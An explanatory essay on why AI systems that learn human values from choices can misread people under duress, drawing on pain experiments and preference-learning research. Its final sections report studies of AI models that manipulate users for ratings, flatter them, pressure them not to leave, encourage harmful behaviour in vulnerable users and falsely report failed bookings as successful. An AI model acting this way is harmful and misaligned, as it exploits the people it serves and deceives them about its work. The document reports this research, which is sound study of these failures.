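An interrogator orders a prisoner to inform on either his brother or his oldest friend, and he names the friend. The noisily rational rule assigns every option a number, so it implies that the prisoner either values his brother more or values the two equally and picked at random. But he may have no ranking of the two betrayals. If they were tied, an extra £100 for naming his brother would be enough to make him do it, and most people would find that idea repulsive. Even if he has no ranking, his answer still enters the data as a ranking.

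Annotators of language models face a mild version of this. They usually have to pick one of two answers and can't reply that the answers are incomparable, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The paper includes a proof that a person in this position will look irrational to the learner, since they may choose differently when the same pair comes up again.

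That matters because of an earlier result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on when a machine should let a person overrule it. A machine has less reason to defer when it has little uncertainty about what the person wants and its model of the person predicts bad choices. So the prisoner, forced into an impossible choice, could have less control over what the system does next. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that systems allow for incomplete preferences and keep track of their own uncertainty. Whoever prepares the data could record "I can't choose" as an answer, even though an interrogator won't accept it.

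### Can a system learn how people choose?

All these errors lie in the assumed link between values and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't learn this link from behaviour alone, which rules out an obvious remedy. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, mistakes included.

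Suppose the system has watched a man for so long that it can predict him perfectly. He hands over his wallet at gunpoint and keeps it otherwise. Each row of this table fits everything he does:

| What the man wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay alive and, after that, to keep his money | Takes the best option he has |
| Nothing at all | Follows a script: hand over the wallet at gunpoint, otherwise keep it |
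| To do exactly what he does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To be shot or, failing that, to lose his money | Takes the worst option he has |

Watching him for longer won't show which row is right, because they all predict the same behavior in every situation. But a helpful system would act very differently depending on which row it believed, and if it believed the last one, it would try to get him shot.

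Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward function and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than a program for the behaviour alone. The script adds almost nothing to that program, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The last row is the first row with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally simple.

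They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the script, because it has to specify exactly where people go wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people valued would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. This argument is informal, but the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

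People still read each other's wishes fairly well. They must be relying on shared assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, such as that a man at gunpoint doesn't want to be shot. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a value learner needs some of them too.

Examining the chooser's reasoning might also help. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Examining her reasoning would reveal which is true, but only to someone who already knew what its parts stood for.

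### How wrong can a choice model be?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct choice model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans in the same order. For the standard choice models, even the slightest error about how much a person discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, rules out any guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which the two have little in common. Small errors in the record of what the person did can be just as damaging.

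Duress makes both mistakes more likely. A man who borrows at a ruinous rate to pay for surgery may care enormously about the surgery or very little about next year, and the loan alone doesn't show which. In the robbery, the learner is wrong about what actions lead to, since it predicts that the man would keep his wallet if he refused, when he would be shot.

These are worst-case results. They show that the learner would make large errors for some reward functions, but not that people's actual values are among them, and a designer who can rule out enough reward functions in advance may avoid the problem. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate describe 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong choice models led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. Improving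 the models is therefore worthwhile, even though Skalse and Abate think none will ever be entirely right.

### Learning from people whose values are known

If behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's values and their mistakes, a designer can supply some of the values. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated people whose reward functions the researchers already knew. The network learned how these people turned rewards into actions, and the researchers worked backwards through it to infer unknown rewards from new behaviour. The method worked only in small grid worlds and ran into serious practical difficulties.

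*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the chooser. The training data came from 1,280 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with the true reward. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked when demonstrators reached for the wrong place, as long as their errors were consistent.

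That is encouraging, because duress also distorts behaviour in fairly consistent ways. A network trained on enough labelled examples of robberies could presumably learn that a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint wants to keep it. But no simulator can supply the true reward for real victims, so a person has to write the labels, and that person adds the normative assumptions by hand.

The method is also reliable only if the behaviour it is used on comes from the same distribution as its training data, so it could fail when the threat is of an unfamiliar kind. Schwarzer and colleagues found that when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a robot might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit. A care system that can cause new kinds of distress could likewise reach situations that nobody has labelled.

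### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try instead to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model the algorithm assumes. Volunteers learned a delivery game in which each move lost them 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. They then compared pairs of short routes.

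The researchers tried to steer participants towards one of two models. In the "partial return" model, which most RLHF uses, people prefer the route that collects more points. In the "regret" model, they prefer the route whose decisions come closer to the best possible play.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each route's score on the chosen model | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
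| Taught people to apply the model | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught the model, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, neither new question moved people significantly towards the intended model, and one moved them significantly towards a different model.

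Answers that fit the assumed model better usually led to better learned rewards, but when people had learned to apply the partial return model, the algorithm did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Only the teaching and the rewording are practical outside the laboratory, because showing people a route's score requires researchers to already know the true rewards.

The approach suits paid annotators better than people in trouble. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out, and these were volunteers playing a game rather than patients with kidney stones. Even answers that fit the regret model perfectly could fail to reveal how bad it is to be robbed. A man who gives up his wallet at gunpoint has made the best decision open to him, so his regret is zero, just as it would be if he had met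 no robber.

### When the system knows people's weaknesses

A good model of how people choose under pressure is also useful for manipulating them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulated systems that picked one video a day from 1,000 for each of 150 users. Each user had five numbers for their tastes and five for their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew all ten numbers and tried to get its videos watched to the end succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for a system that always picked the video the user would like best.

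The first system left users at about −2.4 per day and the second at about +3, on a scale where 0 is the value of spending the time on something else. Among systems that knew only half of the numbers at the start, the one that knew people's weaknesses did more harm at first than the one that knew their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend directly teaching systems what people value, instead of teaching them people's biases and having them deduce the values from behaviour.

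The simulation's result follows partly from its setup, since the users gain nothing from the tricks and the harmful systems optimize only for completed views. But a care system rewarded for relieving distress would have a similarly narrow goal. If it learned that the woman agrees to anything after two nights without sleep, it could give less weight to what she agrees to on the third morning, or it could wait until then to make its requests.

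## What do experiments on pain and relief show?

A system could learn how bad it is to be in pain at all by asking the woman with the kidney stone to choose between a day with the pain and a day without it. Experiments suggest that her answer would depend on whether the system asked her before, during or after the pain, because people are poor at imagining pain in advance and don't remember it as the sum of what they felt at each moment.

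### What people feel, remember and choose

*Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) sets out terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues developed for different kinds of utility. Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects something to feel. Experienced utility is how good or bad it feels while it is happening, and remembered utility is how good or bad the person later recalls it being. Decision utility is what an observer infers from the person's choices, so it is the only kind a learner gets from the noisily rational rule.

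People mostly choose what they predict they will like, and they base many of those predictions on memory. If someone remembers an experience as better than it was, they will do too little to avoid it next time, and a system that learns from their choices will underestimate how much they mind it.

### The cold-water study

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment designed to produce this error. The researchers paid 32 male students $10 each, and the students expected to put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. After each trial he spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. Some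 students did the short trial first and others did the long one first.

Each student then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. Students trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the short one. During the trials, students had also turned a dial to report their discomfort from moment to moment. Of the 21 who reported a clear drop in discomfort as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

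The long trial was the short trial plus 30 seconds of extra pain, yet 22 of the 32 choices were for the long one. Suppose a learner adds up the value of each moment and holds β at 1. To explain these choices, it must give the extra 30 seconds a total value of ln(22/10), or about +0.8, and so treat the added pain as desirable.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake and doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Most students also said that the long trial caused less discomfort overall, and on average they rated its coldest moment as less cold, although it wasn't. They generally knew that the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge, and one muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense".

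The students were offered only two painful trials, though, so their choices couldn't show how either compared with no pain. A learner with this data would assign the wrong value to the last 30 seconds and couldn't infer how the students valued the situation as a whole.

### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and colleagues favour the peak-end rule as the explanation. Under this rule, people looking back on an experience judge it largely by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second series just adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The table adds a still longer series and a painless one for comparison.

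| Discomfort ratings | Total | Mean | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-4-2 | 21 | 4.2 | 5 |
| No discomfort | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system trained to minimise remembered pain would add pain that tapers off. If a painful treatment could end at its worst moment, the system would prolong it at a lower intensity, and its ratings would improve as the patient's total pain rose. Average discomfort also falls from the top of the table to the bottom, so a system trained on that would make the same mistake unless it took duration into account.

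The peak-end rule alone doesn't give a system a reason to hurt someone who is comfortable. An episode with a peak of 8 has a peak-end average of at least 4 unless its ending is pleasant, while a day without pain scores 0. The danger is greatest when every episode in the data is painful, because the system then learns that tapering the pain improves an episode but not how much better it would be to have no episode.

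The people in Varey and Kahneman's study judged someone else's discomfort, as annotators do when they compare two transcripts of a counselling session. Professionals may be no better at this. In a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, doctors and nurses judged their patients' overall discomfort by its worst and final moments, and their judgements were unrelated to the procedure's length. So if an AI counsellor upsets someone and then soothes them, even a reader who compares whole conversations could judge the counsellor too leniently.

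Asking people who have been through both versions doesn't solve the problem either. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to add a period of milder pain to a procedure just to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree if asked beforehand, but most who had experienced both versions would choose the longer one. They would be relying on a faulty memory, even though we usually trust experience over a description.

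### The colonoscopy trial

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried this on 682 outpatients who had agreed to take part in a study. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. For 337 randomly chosen patients, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum, where it caused little discomfort, for up to three minutes before removing it. The other 345 had the usual procedure. Nobody told patients which version they got.

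| | Usual procedure | Gentler, longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending modestly improved how people remembered the procedure, but its effect on whether they returned is less certain. The difference in return rates over about five years could easily be chance (p > 0.20). It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found. The odds of returning were then 41% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 96%. Some patients had no medical need to return, and the researchers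 didn't know what each had been told.

The difference in length between the two groups could also be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that a gentle ending improves memories than that patients will accept more pain in total. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors take special care at the end of a procedure, which seems sensible. But if a hospital system used return visits to measure how little a procedure hurt, the measure would partly reflect how the last three minutes felt.

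### When duration matters

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, object that choosing the longer trial doesn't prove that people ignore duration. Suppose someone judges an episode by its total pain plus the change at the end, with lower scores being better. Pain ratings of 2-5-8 then score 15 + 3 = 18, and 2-5-8-4 scores 19 − 4 = 15. This person counts every minute of pain but still prefers the longer episode because they put a lot of weight on the pain easing at the end.

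They also point out that leaving duration out of a rating is often reasonable. If a friend asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, they want to know what the place is like, and it would be misleading to say "wonderful" just because you had two weeks of slightly better days than usual. People asked to rate a painful episode may interpret the question the same way.

To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein played 27 unpleasant sounds to students through headphones. The sounds lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and varied in loudness. Different groups of students judged them in different ways, and the researchers estimated how much each feature of a sound affected the judgements:

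| How students judged each sound | Weight of peak | Weight of end | Weight of duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated how annoying it was | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Named a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rated it against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between it and the standard sound | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Duration counted for more than twice as much when students compared sounds, chose between them or put a price on them as when they rated them. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation rates that conversation in isolation, so it will probably reveal little about how long the user was upset. Side-by-side comparisons should do better, though the cold-water students were also making a direct comparison. Judging 27 sounds in a row may also have drawn unusual attention to their length, as Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge.

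They are also reluctant to call a preference for good endings an error, because memories and dread are part of life. A patient could reasonably accept a longer colonoscopy if it left them less afraid of the next one. That is a fair point about colonoscopies, but it doesn't apply to the cold-water students, who gave no sign of accepting extra pain for a better memory and mostly believed they were choosing the less painful trial.

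Later evidence supports the peak-end rule as a description of how people rate experiences. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgements of an experience and its peak and end. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so people may be using more of the experience than its peak and end.

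The ending doesn't always matter, either. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* (2020), 47 people finished an exercise test with two extra minutes at an easier pace. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in how breathless they remembered being, and their breathlessness at the end explained no additional variation. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. It also cites a study in which people rating ordinary days largely ignored how the days ended, and their time-weighted average feeling best predicted their ratings. The strength of the peak-end rule depends on the experience and on when someone asks about it, so a designer can't correct for it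 with one fixed formula.

### What people will pay to avoid pain

The price someone asks to endure a pain is more informative than their choice between two pains. Someone who is comfortable and asks for $2 to hear a horrible noise is comparing the noise with silence, so the price is evidence about the situation constant. In Ariely and Loewenstein's pricing experiment, students asked for between one cent and $5.60 per sound.

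Ivo Vlaev, Ben Seymour and colleagues found in 2009 that such prices aren't stable. Volunteers received painful electric shocks and bid in an auction, using money from the experimenters, to avoid more. They offered more to avoid a medium shock when their other recent shocks had been weak than when they had been severe. They also offered more when they had more cash to spend at that moment, although their overall wealth made no difference.

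A care system that used prices like these to decide whose pain to treat would give less weight to someone who was short of cash that day. It could also underrate moderate pain in someone who had just been through severe pain. If the system had let the woman suffer badly on Monday, it might assign less value to relieving her pain on Tuesday.

Asking people to put a price on pain may still be better than the usual method of asking them to rate it from one to ten. AlphaGalileo's *How much does it hurt?*, a press release about more recent research, reports that prices detected the effects of pain relief more consistently than ratings and made it easier to compare people. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, an economist involved in the work, notes that one person's three may be another person's five. These findings are compatible with Vlaev's, because prices can show a painkiller's effect within one experiment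 even if they would be higher or lower overall in another.

### When relief makes pain pleasant

Relief can itself be pleasant. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) applied heat to the arms of 16 volunteers in a brain scanner, for four seconds at a time. In one session, each stimulus was either harmless warmth or moderate pain, with equal chances. In the other, it was either moderate or intense pain. The moderately painful heat was the same in both sessions, averaging about 49 °C. Volunteers rated each sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant).

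The volunteers rated the moderate heat −1.2 when the alternative was warmth, but +1.1, on the pleasant side of the scale, when the alternative was intense pain. In the second case, brain areas associated with reward were more active and some areas associated with pain were less active. Ratings varied a good deal, so not everyone enjoyed the heat. The volunteers felt relief at avoiding something worse, rather than relief after a long pain.

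A system that used only the ratings of moderate heat would correctly infer that people enjoy it more under threat, but it would miss that volunteers were worse off overall in the threatening session, despite their relief. Half of the stimuli in that session were intensely painful, and volunteers rated those −4.0, while they rated the warmth in the milder session +2.6. The average rating was therefore (1.1 − 4.0) / 2 = −1.45 in the threatening session and (−1.2 + 2.6) / 2 = 0.7 in the milder one. Volunteers also reported about twice as much dread in the threatening session.

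The same is true in the relief example. If the woman's relief were so pleasant that her afternoon was worth +1 instead of −1, causing her pain and then relieving it would be worth −10 + 1 = −9, compared with 2 for helping her twice. The afternoon would have to be worth more than 12 for causing the pain to be the better plan. Measuring how people feel from moment to moment would show this, if the system counted the painful moments as well as the relief.

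### What calm people get wrong about pain

People who are calm find it hard to imagine how they will feel and act when they aren't, so a system can't necessarily get around unreliable memories by asking people beforehand. The economist George Loewenstein calls this difficulty the hot/cold empathy gap. Read and Loewenstein cite a 1984 study of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they didn't want an anaesthetic this time, and then changed their minds.

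In an experiment, Read and Loewenstein asked people how much pain from ice-cold water they would accept for various sums of money. Some had felt a sample of the pain minutes earlier, some a week earlier, and some had only read a description. Those who had only read about it accepted more pain than the others, even though they gave similar estimates of how intense it would be. So a person can give a sensible estimate of a pain's intensity and still not grasp what it would be like to endure it.

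Attention also mattered. Some people concentrated on the sensations while their hand was in the water, and others were distracted. The distracted group was less willing to go through it again just afterwards, but more willing a week later. Read and Loewenstein had predicted this. Their theory was that distracted people are left with the distress of the pain, which fades, while people who concentrate on the sensation form a more lasting memory of it. A system that distracted patients during treatment and surveyed them a week later could therefore get answers that were too favourable.

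This weakens but doesn't defeat the proposal to learn the situation constant by questioning the woman while she is well. Suppose she imagines a morning of untreated pain as −5 when it would really be −10. She would expect the plan of pain followed by relief to be worth −5 − 1 = −6 and would accept it for 8 extra units of help instead of 13, so the system would set c at −15 instead of −20.

It would do too little to prevent kidney stones, but it wouldn't cause one. The painful plan would appeal to her without compensation only if she imagined a morning of agony as worth more than 3, which is better than three lifts to the shops. Calm people can badly misjudge how severe a pain would be and still know they don't want it.

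### What the experiments leave out

The pain in most of these studies was mild or brief. The heat lasted four seconds, the longest sound 22.5 seconds and the long cold-water trial a minute and a half. Colonoscopies were longer and, at their worst, much more painful, but about nine in ten patients received sedation or pain relief. None of these experiences resembles two nights with a kidney stone or months of captivity. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people might stop ignoring duration when a pain lasts far longer than they expected.

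The participants had also agreed to take part. The cold-water students tried the water for five seconds before deciding. In the colonoscopy trial, 51 of the 733 patients approached declined, and they were older and less likely to have been to college than those who accepted. The data don't include the choices of people who refuse to be hurt for research, who may well value pain differently from people who volunteer.

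The volunteers in these experiments also didn't have to please the person hurting them to make the pain stop. A prisoner who begs an interrogator for water may be thinking about what the interrogator wants to hear, and may expect the pain to return whatever he says. Researchers can't ethically recreate that in a laboratory, so a system that learned about pain from volunteers would have to guess how far the lessons apply to people who could not refuse.

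## Do today's AI systems reward distress or dependence?

The researchers who put students' hands in cold water also measured the students' discomfort from moment to moment, but companies that run chatbots and social media mostly see whether people clicked a thumbs-up and whether they came back. Good evidence shows that people give positive feedback to systems that harm them. Some evidence, though only from simulated users, shows that a model trained on such feedback can learn to bring about whatever state in the user leads to positive feedback. No published study appears to show a system causing suffering in order to relieve it, as happens in the relief example.

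### High ratings for harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead someone to adopt false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement with the AI's, or hand personal decisions over to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis.

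The team studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, as did those in which the user had clearly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, probably because many of them said they regretted it. So ratings reflect some harm, if the user has noticed it before rating the conversation.

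The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a better reply. Claude sorted the conversations and made some mistakes. The researchers also compared ratings by type of harm, so the results don't show whether people in distress rate differently from people at ease.

High ratings from users don't necessarily carry over into training, either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies of these kinds, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected answers were harmful about as often as the answers in general, so the preference model neither favoured harmful answers nor reliably penalised them.

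Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model's harmful behaviour can raise its ratings in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The quarrels were minor by design, and participants only said what they intended to do. But some of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the conversation.

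### Wanting more and liking it less

Dependence takes longer to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it act warm and eager for a relationship with some participants, and cold and formal with others.

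In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People with a warm version still reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with a cold version.

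Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A warm version produces an estimated one extra case of this for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discusses personal matters instead of politics, the estimate is one for every 11.

Training usually relies on ratings of single conversations, which would overstate how much people will like a warm model after a month. This may already have made models warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

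If people feel sad when one conversation ends, the next could also relieve that sadness, and a system that measured only the relief would count it as a benefit. But the study didn't test whether the next conversation relieved anyone. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers had also made the model warm on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show a system learning to make people attached.

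Some users describe much stronger reactions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because they seemed to have no one else. Such accounts can't show how common these reactions are.

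*CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot encourages a user's growing dependence on it. A simulated user first asks the chatbot what to do about minor matters, later asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and ends up struggling to decide anything without it.

### When a companion app won't say goodbye

Companion apps mostly make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when someone tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

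The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The bot gave one of six scripted replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people each read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
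|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment or guilt explained it. They also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave. An app that took staying as a sign that people wanted to keep talking would usually be wrong.

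The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It creates curiosity that the person can satisfy only by staying. Curiosity isn't really suffering, but an app that counted messages would make the same mistake as the learner in the relief example. Tracking how many customers quit might not correct this mistake, because the reply made people no more inclined to quit than the neutral one did.

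The audit shows how common these replies are, but not what causes them. Training for engagement could produce them, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative is to imitate manipulative text from the internet. Some of these apps also offer millions of characters, a few of which are presumably designed to be clingy.

### Paying to keep something you wish didn't exist

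Social media provides the clearest measurement of people choosing something they would rather not have around. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some students could be selected to do it, and the payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly. If everyone else stayed on the platform, users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. These figures alone suggest the platforms benefit students a lot.

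The researchers then asked how much users valued deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. By their own valuations, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

The answers are consistent if being left out is worse than nobody having the platform. Economists usually set the value of not using a product to zero, just as the naive learner set the value of "nothing done" to zero in every situation. Bursztyn and colleagues instead let that value depend on how many other people use the product. The amount a user must be paid to quit alone is the value of using TikTok minus the value of being left out. Since that amount is $55 and using TikTok is worth −$24, being left out must be worth −$79.

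| | Kidney stone, per step | TikTok, for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The situation never arises | 0 | $0 |
| In the situation, without relief | −10 (untreated pain) | −$79 (others use it, you don't) |
| In the situation, with relief | −1 (pain and the drug) | −$24 (everyone uses it, including you) |
| Gap that choices inside the situation reveal | 9 | $55 |

The students really would demand $55 to quit, and the woman really does want the painkiller, but neither choice shows that the situation is worth being in. The researchers found out whether it was by asking about the situation itself, which the care system failed to do.

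They also checked whether students simply disliked technology companies or wanted other people to spend less time on their phones. If so, students should also have wanted to get rid of navigation apps such as Google Maps, but they placed a large positive value on having them.

The exact dollar figures are less certain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Students also thought the campus-wide Instagram shutdown had only about a 45% chance of happening, although those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform.

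In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) note that a company in this position can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their earlier paper gives the example of the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone, which teenagers reportedly dread. The experiment doesn't show that TikTok or Instagram set out to do anything similar. The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out, which can arise just because their friends are there.

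### What a model can learn from its users' ratings

Unlike the studies above, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed a system learning to harm users for better feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used other language models to play the users, and further trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

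In one task, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers set up the task so that users who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the harmful step. It had learned to raise its later ratings by changing what users did. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, and users gave the higher ratings out of pleasure rather than relief.

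In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged only them. About 98% of a random sample of its conversations would therefore have looked like good therapy. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also mostly missed the problem.

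The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to improve the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In a third task, the model learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped these false claims, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

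This is good evidence that ratings can teach a model to manipulate people who reward manipulation, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward it. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and none of the tasks let the model upset someone and then earn a good rating for comforting them.

### Would other judges do better?

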